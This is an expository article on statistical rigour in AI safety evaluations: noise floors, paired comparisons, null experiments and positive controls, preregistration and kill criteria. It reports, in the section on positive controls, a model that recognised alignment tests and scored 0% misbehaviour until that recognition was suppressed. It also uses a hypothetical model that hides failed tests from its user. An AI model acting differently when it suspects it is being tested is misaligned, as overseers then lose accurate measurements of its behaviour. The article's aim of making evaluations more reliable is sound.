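# Pre-registered stopping rules and noise-floor null experiments in AI safety research

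## What would it mean to fix null experiments and stopping rules in advance?

Empirical AI safety researchers give a model tasks, or examine the numbers inside it, to find out whether it behaves as its developers intend and whether some change to its training makes it behave better. Almost every such project depends on an instrument, meaning whatever the researchers build to measure or detect something in a model, such as a set of test scenarios with a scoring program or a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Teams usually build the instrument first, use it to study their question, and learn later (sometimes after publication) how large a reading it gives when there is nothing to find.

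The proposal to reverse that order combines three commitments. The team runs a null experiment before building the full instrument. This experiment is designed so that the effect the team is looking for is absent, which means any reading is error. The team also preregisters the study by publishing a time-stamped statement of its hypotheses, methods and analysis before seeing the data. Finally, it sets a kill criterion in advance, which is the result that would end the project.

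A team can adopt a null experiment, a published plan or a kill criterion without the others, because each guards against a different mistake. A null experiment catches a faulty instrument even if the team keeps the experiment private. A published plan lets readers check whether the analysis changed after the results came in, but it doesn't reveal a faulty instrument. For example, Gringras registered hypotheses for *Safety Under Scaffolding* before testing how the software wrapped around six leading models changes their measured safety. Such a plan fixes the analysis but leaves the researcher free to continue with the subject whatever the results. A kill criterion can also stay private. The blog post *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* (2026) recommends writing the plan in a text file, computing a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), and setting the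 experiment's code to not run if the file no longer matches the hash. The researcher can still make a new file and hash, so this protects against drift and forgetfulness more than against deliberate changes.

### The two kinds of instrument

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, while alignment evaluations have to determine whether it will misbehave given the chance, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of scenarios in which the model lied or broke a rule. The rate is produced by a harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes as the infrastructure that supplies instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. The grader is often a language model, called a judge, that reads the transcript and decides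 whether the conduct counts as misbehaviour. Changing any of these parts can change the rate even when the model stays the same, and the model's own outputs vary from one run to the next.

Interpretability tools look inside the model instead. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the researcher Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said these tools are necessary because developers "grow" AI models rather than design them, so nobody has a blueprint to consult. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a linear probe, researchers collect activations from texts with and without some property, such as deception, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. They can then use the probe to score new texts. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that needs no labels. It is trained to rebuild each list of activations from a few of its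 many thousands of "features", in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

Both tools return numbers whatever data the researcher gives them. For example, a linear probe can separate texts that someone labelled by tossing a coin, if the lists are long enough and there are few enough examples.

### A team with 200 scenarios

Suppose a team has written 200 test scenarios that each give a model a chance to misbehave, perhaps by hiding a failed software test from its user. The model misbehaves in 40 of them (20%). The team hopes a new round of training will lower that rate, so it trains the model, runs the 200 scenarios again and counts how many now show misbehavior.

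The simplest null experiment leaves out the training. The team runs the unchanged model through the unchanged harness twice and compares the two counts of misbehaviour as if the intervention had happened between them. Repeating this many times gives the noise floor, which is the size of difference the harness produces when nothing relevant has changed. If misbehaviour falls by less than the noise floor, the team has no grounds for crediting the intervention.

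Running the null "before building the full instrument" has to mean running it on a rough version, since a null needs something to produce a reading. Anthropic advises teams to start an evaluation with 20 to 50 simple tasks, and a prototype of that size can already go through a null run, although its noise floor will be higher than the full instrument's. Some nulls take almost no effort. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when separately trained models are merged, required four runs of the same computation at identical settings to agree to the last bit. Together with related checks, this showed that one estimate was pure noise before any conclusion depended on it.

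Other nulls take real work. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) tested whether DPO, a training method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, leaves a mark on activations that stands out from ordinary variation between training runs. Before training any of these DPO runs, the project committed a document fixing the recipe, the random seeds, the null, the comparison and four possible verdicts: DPO separates from the noise, DPO does not separate from the noise, the noise band is degenerate, or there is too little data. The project reached the second verdict because the rule required every comparison to fall outside the noise band, and some did not. The measured difference was still large enough that it would have passed for a finding without the null.

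A null experiment cannot show that an instrument is able to detect an effect, because an instrument that always reads zero would pass. Researchers therefore also need a positive control, a run in which they plant a known effect to check that the instrument can find it. The team with 200 scenarios could test a model deliberately trained to misbehave, or give the judge transcripts of known misconduct. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case in which the two checks together overturned a reading. The instrument measured how much of a given direction in a model's activations lies inside a "moral subspace", a region built from moral content. At the position where the model decides whether to refuse a request, directions known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the null for random directions was 0.557. Because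 the instrument scored known moral directions below chance, a low score for any other direction at that position was not evidence that moral content was absent. These findings come from a single research programme on four models, with each kind of failure established on only one or two of them, but the reasoning behind using both checks does not depend on the sample.

Even with a positive control, an evaluation can miss misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misbehaviour on existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising the tests, and when researchers suppressed that recognition inside it, the rate rose to about 8%. Planted transcripts would have shown that the judge worked, but would not have revealed this effect.

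### Stopping the data and stopping the project

"Stopping rule" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In statistics it usually means a rule for when to stop collecting data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) asked authors to fix that rule before collection begins and to report it. They accepted even a rule like "until the end of the semester", provided the results could not influence it. In their simulations on random data, a researcher who began with 10 observations per condition, tested after each further one, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 observations per condition found a false effect 22% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. The DPO experiment avoided this problem by fixing the number of training steps in advance, rather than looking at the measurement and then deciding whether to train more.

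A kill criterion ends the whole project, not just data collection for one experiment. The team with 200 scenarios might stop collecting data on schedule, find no fall in misbehaviour, and start on a new variant of the training. It could repeat this indefinitely, even if every experiment were sound. Its kill criterion might be to give up the approach if three variants have all failed to beat the noise floor by a given date.

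There is normally a gap between a stopping rule and an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as success. The example plan in *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* concerns a method for compressing models. The method succeeds if its error is below 0.85 of the baseline's and the controls behave as expected. The project stops if the error exceeds the baseline's, overall or in any single part of the test. An overall error of 0.93 of the baseline's, with no part worse than baseline, meets neither condition. A plan that doesn't cover this range leaves out the hard part, because projects linger there.

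The same post also lists a failed control among its reasons for abandoning a project, which seems wrong, or at least badly labelled. If an uncompressed model does not score perfectly, the measuring pipeline is broken and the idea remains untested. Abandoning the project then would risk a false stop, where a project ends even though its effect was real and worth having. Elsewhere the post gives better advice, which is to record the result as inconclusive and redesign the experiment.

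A kill criterion should also state how much of the research it would end. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which tries to predict when a model in training will acquire an ability, includes a "kill ledger" of everything that failed as registered. The ledger separates full kill criteria from predictions that were merely false. One kill criterion was met because no forecasting method worked on small algorithmic tasks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The research continued with language models and a revised protocol. That may well have been right, but it means the criterion ended only one approach and not the larger project. Readers can judge whether a team kept its word only if the plan made clear which of the two the criterion would end.

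### How an honest team fools itself

Simmons and colleagues coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices of data, method and analysis that a researcher can vary until a wanted result appears. To show the effect of these choices, they ran an experiment with real participants and "found", with statistical significance, that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than hearing a control song. In simulations on random numbers, combining four common freedoms (choosing between two outcome measures, adding observations, adjusting for gender, and dropping one of three conditions) produced a false positive 61% of the time. They attributed the problem to ambiguous choices and the researcher's desire for a result rather than to malice, since people are good at finding reasons for the option that suits them.

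Even a team that runs only one analysis can lose the usual error rates if it chooses that analysis after seeing the data, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Let *y* be the data and *φ* be all the analysis choices. If the team fixes *φ* beforehand, it computes a test T(*y*; *φ*), and the usual error rates hold. If it makes the choices after looking at the data, it computes T(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), and different data would have led to a different test. The error rate then depends on the tests the team would have run on other possible data, as well as the one it ran.

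Suppose the 200 scenarios show hardly any overall improvement, but misbehaviour has dropped sharply in those where the model uses software tools. The team remembers that its training examples mostly involved tools, so restricting the analysis to those scenarios seems sensible, and may be. Had the drop appeared in the other scenarios, the team could have said that the training generalises and that the tool-use cases were too hard. Either way, the team runs only one analysis, in good faith, but it is chosen after seeing the results. AI experiments offer many more such choices, from the wording of prompts to the handling of refusals, and Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that trying another one takes seconds and costs pennies.

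Fixing null experiments and stopping rules in advance matters more when measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken concede that forking paths would not be a major problem where real differences are large and measurement error is small. If the intervention cut the number of bad scenarios from 40 to two, the team could skip most of these precautions.

### Commitment against freedom

Committing in advance seems useful because people cannot feel their own bias at work. "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside," Nanda (2025) writes in *My Research Process*; it feels like doing research. Past effort makes this worse, because a team that has spent a year on an instrument has a strong motive to see promise in one more variant. Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it judges that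 it made significant tactical errors. It kept improving the autoencoders' scores on reconstructing activations without knowing what score would show that they were useful. Writing down a kill criterion at the start would have made the team face that question early.

The opposite intuition is that researchers in a young field do not yet know what they are looking for. Nanda also warns that testing hypotheses from a list can mislead during exploration, when the most likely explanation is usually one nobody has thought of. Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind team's post, makes the stronger claim that important breakthroughs tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their work would be good for. Vaccaro answers a milder form of this worry by noting that preregistration permits any amount of exploration so long as researchers label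 it as such. That is a fair defence of publishing plans but a weaker one of kill criteria, because labelling work as exploratory does not save a project that ends under a rule its team wrote in the first month, when they knew least about the subject.

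## How much does an evaluation score move when nothing has changed?

The team with 200 scenarios counted 40 cases of misbehaviour in its first run. If it reruns the harness on the same model, it may count 36, or 45. The model samples its answers at random, the judge may reach a different verdict on the same conduct, and the servers may be slower that day. Reruns capture the noise from all three sources, but not from anything the team holds fixed. For example, they don't show how much the count would change with 200 different scenarios, or with the slightly different model that repeating the same training recipe would produce. A noise figure therefore means little unless readers know what the team let vary when measuring it.

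### Sampled answers and a finite set of scenarios

A language model writes by drawing each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution, so it can hide a failed software test in one run and report it in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another set of the same size and quality would happen to include more easy ones or more hard ones. The two add up exactly:

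total variance = data variance + prediction variance

For a yes-or-no outcome such as misbehaviour, let *u* be the probability that the model misbehaves in a given scenario, and let *p* be the average of *u* over all scenarios. The total variance of a single verdict is *p*(1 − *p*). The data variance is the variance of *u* across scenarios, and the prediction variance is the average of *u*(1 − *u*).

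At a 20% rate, the total variance is always 0.16, but it can be split in any proportion between data variance and prediction variance. If the model always misbehaves in 40 of the scenarios and never in the other 160, all the variance is data variance, and every rerun gives a count of exactly 40. If the model instead has a 20% chance of misbehaving in every scenario, all the variance is prediction variance, and the count varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5.7 scenarios. A single run can't distinguish these cases, because both produce a count of about 40.

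A score that comes out the same on every rerun can still be very uncertain. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would always reproduce the two-question lead. But a fresh set of 100 questions would move each score by about five, so the lead is no reason to think the second model is better. A team can ignore this data noise only if it cares about just those 100 questions. An alignment team almost never has such a narrow interest, because a deployed model will face situations outside the 200 scenarios it was tested on.

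Teams often try to reduce the noise in an evaluation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random each token choice is. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature made the reruns look steadier mainly by replacing prediction noise with data noise, which reruns don't measure.

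Agents take many steps and use tools, and their scores vary between runs even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzes 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two versions of the surrounding software. Most papers report a score from one run per task. In this data, that score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Attempts at the same task usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

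### Comparing scenario by scenario

The standard error of a rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With 200 scenarios and a 20% rate, it is 2.8 points. The team wants to compare the rates before and after training. If the two rates were independent, their variances would add, giving the difference a standard error of 2.8 × √2 = 4.0 points. When nothing has changed, the difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. To fall outside that range, it must exceed about 7.8 points, which would mean a drop from 40 scenarios with misbehaviour to 24.

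The two rates aren't independent, though, because both runs use the same scenarios, and one that elicits bad behavior before training will probably elicit it afterwards. Suppose the count falls from 40 to 30. If ten scenarios went from bad to good and none went the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 25 improved and 15 got worse, the net change is still ten, but the evidence is much weaker. Wang shows that the standard error of a paired difference is roughly the square root of the number of scenarios whose verdict changed. That is 3.2 scenarios in the first case and 6.3 in the second, so the fall of ten is 3.2 standard errors in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The unpaired calculation gives a standard error of eight scenarios in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish either fall from noise.

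In symbols, with *A* and *B* as the verdicts before and after training:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The more the two sets of verdicts agree about which scenarios are dangerous, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise in the difference.

Wang measured how much pairing reduces the standard error in practice by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference was close to that of a single score, so pairing removes the factor of √2. For the team with 200 scenarios, this rule of thumb lowers the threshold for a significant difference from 7.8 points to 1.96 × 2.8 = 5.5 points, or about 11 scenarios.

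The rule works because, as Wang found, the values of *u* roughly follow a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution. This distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, so the model nearly always succeeds on some questions, nearly always fails on others, and is erratic on relatively few. Under that distribution, data variance and prediction variance each make up exactly half of the total variance, and pairing two similar models cancels the data variance.

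It is not known whether misbehaviour follows the same pattern, since all of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers. A model that misbehaves rarely, with no scenario reliably triggering it, would be closer to the case where every scenario carries a 20% risk. Pairing would then gain almost nothing, and the bar would stay near 7.8. Wang also does not correct for clustered questions. If the team wrote its 200 scenarios as ten variants each of 20 basic situations, it has less independent evidence than 200 unrelated scenarios would provide, and both figures are too low.

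Repeating each scenario several times and averaging the verdicts shrinks the prediction variance. How much that helps depends heavily on whether the team also pairs. The differences needed to clear the noise in the running example, assuming Wang's Beta distribution and an intervention that affects all scenarios alike, are:

| | One run on each side | Ten runs on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 7.8 points | 5.8 points |
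| Paired | 5.5 points | 1.8 points |

Pairing explains an apparent disagreement about whether repeated runs are worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues studied the scores of single models on a code benchmark and found that averaging repeats narrowed the confidence interval by at most 23%, which makes repeats look like a poor use of money. Wang recommends averaging as a way to detect differences several times smaller. A single model's score contains the full data variance, which repeats cannot reduce. Under the Beta distribution, averaging could never narrow the interval by more than 29%, and a limit of 23% would be expected if prediction noise made up about 40% of the variance. In a paired comparison, most of the data variance cancels, so what remains is largely prediction noise, which repeats can reduce. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show both effects. For a model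 scoring 50%, averaging lowers the detectable difference from 11 points to 8 without pairing, and from 8 points to between 2 and 4 with pairing.

The 1.8 in the table is optimistic because training will probably help more in some scenarios than in others, and may do harm in a few. This unevenness adds data variance to the difference, and repeats don't reduce it. That variance can be small, however. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, and found that the data part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the prediction part. With pairing alone, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of each model) raised it to 3.5.

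With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a team that averages over many repeats also needs to decide the smallest effect it cares about.

### Running the harness against itself

The formulas rest on assumptions about the scenarios, and a team can check them by measuring its own harness:

1. Freeze the configuration. This covers the model version, the scenarios, the prompts, the temperature, the tools, the time and memory limits, and the judge with its instructions.
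2. Run the whole harness several times, from the first prompt to the final score, and keep every transcript and verdict.
3. Calculate *s*, the standard deviation of the scores.
4. Treat a gap between two single runs as unresolved if it is smaller than about 1.96 × *s* × √2.

The threshold includes a factor of √2 because both runs in a comparison are noisy. "Unresolved" means the intervention may have worked but the evaluation was too coarse to detect an effect. If the team averages *k* runs on each side, it can divide the threshold by √*k*.

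Suppose five runs of the unchanged model give 40, 36, 45, 38 and 41 cases of misbehaviour. Then *s* is 3.4 scenarios, or 1.7 points, and the threshold is 4.7 points. This is slightly lower than the 5.5 points from Wang's rule, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could easily be anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.9 points. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it assumes that the team knows the true standard deviation exactly.

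The team can get a better estimate of *s*² from the same five runs by calculating the variance of the verdict within each scenario, averaging it over all the scenarios, and dividing by 200, instead of comparing the five totals. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of the estimate from the totals. Every simulated question was a coin toss, which favours this method, but its advantage is general.

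Estimating noise from individual scenarios is the better method, but it assumes that noise affects each scenario independently. An overloaded server can affect many scenarios in the same run, and that shows up only in the totals. It makes sense to calculate both estimates, and to look for a shared cause if the totals vary far more than the individual scenarios would predict.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, followed roughly this procedure before comparing any models on their benchmark, which asks models to count objects in 1,586 images. They ran six models three times with each of three ways of asking the question. They point out that a standard deviation from three runs is nearly useless, so they pooled all 18 combinations and got a standard deviation of 0.70 points. This sets the threshold at 1.93 points, and they call any smaller difference flat.

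They also conclude that the noise depends on the model. Individual standard deviations ranged from 0.04 points for GPT-6 Astra under one condition to 1.26 for Kimi K3 under another, which would put the thresholds anywhere between 0.1 and 3.5 points. However, 18 estimates from three runs each would scatter widely even if every model were equally noisy, and the largest would be around 1.3 by chance alone. Kimi K3 probably does vary more than the others, since it was clearly the noisiest under two of the three conditions, but the very low figures for GPT-6 Astra come from too few runs to rely on.

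*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports a much noisier case. Lehmann and Vahdati had models write and revise their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and scored each version once on 20 games. They then ran one finished harness nine more times without changing it. The ten scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4 on a 100-point scale, with a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 4.0. By the formula above, two single runs of this harness would have to differ by 11 points before the difference meant much.

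The original score was 53.6, five points above the mean and the second highest of the ten. The researchers had picked this harness after seeing the results, and it had improved unusually much over its first version, so some drop was to be expected when the run was repeated. The harness had still clearly improved, since all ten runs of the final version beat the first version's score of 20.4. But 15 of the 27 harnesses in the study changed by less than five points between the first version and the last, and one run per version isn't enough to tell which of those got better.

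Lehmann and Vahdati didn't repeat every evaluation because it would have cost too much. Their whole programme cost at least $18,000 in model usage, and evaluating every version ten times would have cost about $145,000. Repeating one configuration and using its *s* for the others is the obvious way to save money, but they warn that one harness can't supply a universal threshold. For the SWE-bench agents, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a threshold of 4.2 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that the two- or three-point improvements that papers report may be noise.

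*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder rule, used in a system for testing models on business software. A change to an agent counts as "no result" unless it shifts the score by more than the range of scores in the changed version plus the range in the unchanged version plus a fixed tolerance, with at least five repeats of each version. This rule is easy to explain and assumes little about the shape of the noise, but it is very strict. With normally distributed scores, two ranges of five runs add up to about 4.7 times *s*, compared with 2.8 times *s* for the single-run rule. The range also grows as a team adds repeats, so collecting more evidence makes a real effect harder to establish.

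### The judge and the machines

Rerunning the whole harness mixes the model's randomness with the judge's. To separate them, the team can keep the transcripts from one run and have the judge score them again, so that any change in verdict comes from the judge. Grynets and colleagues did this with a judge that assessed translated database code at temperature 0, and its verdict changed on 16.2% of the repeated items.

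If the judge in the running example were equally unstable, it would change about 32 of its 200 verdicts on a second reading. Most of those changes would cancel, because a flip towards misbehaviour is as likely as a flip away from it, but the total would still typically shift by about 5.7 scenarios, or 2.8 points. That gives a threshold of about 5.6 points from the judge alone, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same, which is as large as the whole noise floor under Wang's rule. A judge that looks for lies or broken rules could be more or less steady than one that compares database code. Researchers can measure its steadiness with little effort by scoring old transcripts again.

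Averaging the judge's scores over several readings of each transcript reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently scores too high or too low. That bias matters less when the team compares two versions of a model, provided that it is the same for both.

The computers that run an evaluation also affect the score. Segato's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, published by Anthropic, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out command-line tasks. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. The researchers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

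Part of the reason is that a strict limit kills a task whenever its memory use briefly spikes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% when tasks could use three times the recommended amount. Success rates barely changed over that range, apparently because most of the agents that crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond three times the recommendation, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, because the agents could now install large software packages and run heavy test suites. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science tools, which works with plenty of memory but crashes without it. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch would pass under either setting. The resource limit therefore affects which approaches succeed, and can reverse the ranking of two models.

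The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across ten attempts at each of 227 problems, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.5 points. Segato advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the settings are documented and matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

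In an alignment evaluation, a crash can wrongly improve the score, which can be worse than losing a point. If the container runs out of memory before the software test fails, the model never gets the chance to hide the failure, and a harness that doesn't check for crashes will record the scenario as good behaviour. The same model could then appear safer on a cheaper cluster with less memory. The team should count crashes separately and distrust a comparison between two runs if their crash rates differ.

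A fixed resource limit also causes no variation between reruns on the same machines. Its effect shows up only in comparisons between different set-ups, so a low *s* measured on one cluster doesn't justify comparing that cluster's scores with another's.

### What the reruns leave out

The team's intervention is a round of training, so rerunning the evaluation on an unchanged model doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The reruns can help show that one particular trained model behaves differently from the old one, but not that the training recipe was responsible, because the same recipe with a different random seed might have produced a model that behaves like the old one.

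In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely improved, so they spent several weeks building five more training datasets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which sets the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the data. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark, with no randomness in how they answered. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting.

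Three training runs suggest that training noise is roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark. This ratio is imprecise because there were so few runs and one of them accounts for most of the noise. The model from that run also failed to answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary variation, and a threshold based on a standard deviation describes breakdowns poorly. In Wang's results, pairs of models that differed only in their training seed produced more significant differences than chance predicts on one benchmark and fewer on another.

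If training added a standard deviation of 4.4 points in the running example, as it did for Greek accuracy, the threshold would rise from 5.5 points to about 10. This is only an illustration, because the 4.4 figure comes from a very different task, but it shows why the team needs a null experiment that repeats the training with new seeds. The DPO experiment described earlier did this when it compared its effect with ordinary variation between training runs. Testing one trained model ten times would measure that model's score precisely, but not how much scores vary between training runs.

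The Greek study also shows that an evaluation reporting several numbers needs a separate noise floor for each. Accuracy varied by almost eight points, while all three models reasoned in Greek essentially all the time.

Small changes in wording can also shift a score by more than the rerun noise. Zhang and colleagues replaced "are there" with "are visible" in their counting questions, and the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash rose by 6.7 points, about three and a half times their noise threshold. Either phrasing would have been a reasonable choice. If the alignment team makes small edits to its prompts between the first measurement and the second, it can't use its reruns to determine how much of the change came from the edits. To measure sensitivity to wording, it would have to write several versions of each scenario and treat the version as another source of variance.

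Changes by an outside provider are harder to control, because the team may not know about them. Lehmann and Vahdati checked that the recorded settings were identical for all ten runs of their harness, but the first run was in August and the others were in September, and they couldn't rule out changes by the provider. Segato mentions that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though nobody has measured this formally. Alternating between the old model and the new one over the same few days spreads such drift across both. If the judge is a hosted model, the team should have it score the old transcripts again alongside the new ones instead of relying on verdicts from months ago.

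Finally, the questions can be faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as checks that were too loose and instructions that were too rigid. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, twice the effect of the resource limits. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so these defects matter less for choosing the better of two models than for a safety team that has to report whether a model misbehaves in 20% of cases or in 8%. Flaws can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal about coding ability because of design problems and contamination, meaning that models had seen the material during training.

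A score can have any of these faults and still be stable. Grynets and colleagues once compared their database translator with an empty translation, which contained no code. The empty translation scored better on every headline measure they had published up to then. One of those measures compared the output of the translated code with the output of the original. On 11 of the first 20 programs the original printed nothing, so the empty translation matched it perfectly and would have done so on every rerun.

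## Can the instrument tell a real signal from a random one?

The empty translation that outscored a working database translator was an accidental null experiment, and it exposed a fault that reruns would have missed. To find such faults on purpose, researchers have to test the instrument on something that lacks the property it is meant to detect but resembles the real thing in other respects.

### The dead salmon and the resting brains

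The best-known experiment of this kind comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and software tests each voxel for a difference between two conditions. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what each person was feeling. They compared the photograph periods with rest periods, and counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it was in a cluster of at least three such voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels met this standard, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

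At that threshold, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives by chance. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like active brain regions. When the researchers applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even after they loosened the error limit from 5% to 25%. Every major software package offered such corrections, but in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* had used one.

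In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested whether the corrections worked. They took scans of 499 healthy people who had no task to do in the scanner, invented a timetable of tasks, and analysed the scans as though the volunteers had followed it. They also compared random groups of these volunteers with each other. They ran 3 million analyses in three popular software packages, and a sound method should have produced false positives in 5% of them.

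Methods that tested each voxel separately kept false positives within the 5% limit, but methods that tested clusters produced too many. Cluster methods mark every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then test whether any connected group of marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. With a preliminary threshold of 0.01, false positives appeared in 50% or more of the analyses, according to NISOX's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), and Discover Magazine put the worst cases at 70%. With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still nearly always above 5%.

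The formulas assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, and that the images are equally smooth throughout the brain. Real scans violate both assumptions. Simulated noise built on the same assumptions would have hidden the problem, so the test had to use real recordings. The test also uncovered a 15-year-old bug in one of the packages.

One of the main objections to the study concerned its tone. *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) called its conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they concentrated on the highest error rates. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols had already corrected the original paper for implying that the problem affected a large share of the literature. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), they estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 published fMRI studies had used the worst setting.

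The other objection was that resting scans might not be a true null. All the volunteers had the same imaginary timetable, so they could have been reacting alike to something real, such as the start of the scan. Eklund and colleagues gave each volunteer a different random timetable, and the error rates didn't fall. But they did find unwanted signals in the resting scans. A permutation test, which doesn't rely on the two faulty assumptions, still produced too many false positives in some analyses, especially with scans from one of the three sites. The excess disappeared when they removed artefacts, apparently from breathing and heartbeat, and tested for decreases as well as increases. Researchers who build a null therefore have to check that it contains no other signal the instrument could pick up.

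### Four ways to remove the signal

Unlike brain researchers, AI researchers can randomise the network itself. Suppose a team has a linear probe that detects deception from a model's activations with 85% accuracy. The team could run several null experiments, each testing a different explanation for that figure.

The easiest null experiment to run is to shuffle the labels. The team keeps the activations, reassigns "deceptive" and "honest" at random, fits a new probe, and repeats this many times to see how accurate a probe can be by chance. If the probe fitted to the real labels is clearly more accurate, the team can rule out overfitting but not a confound. For example, the deceptive texts may be longer, or contain more words like "secret". Shuffling breaks the labels' link to those properties as well as to deception, so a probe that detects only length or word choice would also beat the shuffled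 labels.

Randomising the model's weights controls for some of these confounds. The texts and the architecture stay the same, but the network has learned nothing, so whatever the probe finds must come from the texts. If the probe does much better on the trained model, training has added something, though the model may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 work showing that probes can pick up information that a model carries along from its input but never uses.

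The team can also keep the trained model and replace the probe's direction with random ones. Reblitz-Richardson's "moral subspace" measurement failed this test, because known moral directions scored below random ones. Passing the test shows that not just any direction would work, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the concept it is labeled with. For example, a direction for formal language might beat random directions at detecting deception if the liars in the dataset happened to write formally.

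A placebo intervention leaves out only the active ingredient, as Eklund's imaginary tasks did. For the team with 200 scenarios, the placebo could be a round of training of the same length on ordinary conversations. Suppose the real training cuts misbehaviour from 40 scenarios to 24, and the placebo cuts it to 26. Both drops are larger than the noise floor of about 11 scenarios, so if the team had only compared the unchanged model with itself, the real training would have looked effective. But the real training beat the placebo by only two scenarios, so the team has little reason to credit the content of its training. If the placebo had had no effect, the team could rule out a general effect of further training, but it still wouldn't know whether the model behaves better or has only become better at recognising tests.

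### Checking that the instrument can detect anything

An instrument that never detects anything would pass all of these null experiments, so they too need a positive control. For instance, a correction for multiple tests can be so strict that a living brain's scan shows no activity, like the salmon's corrected scan.

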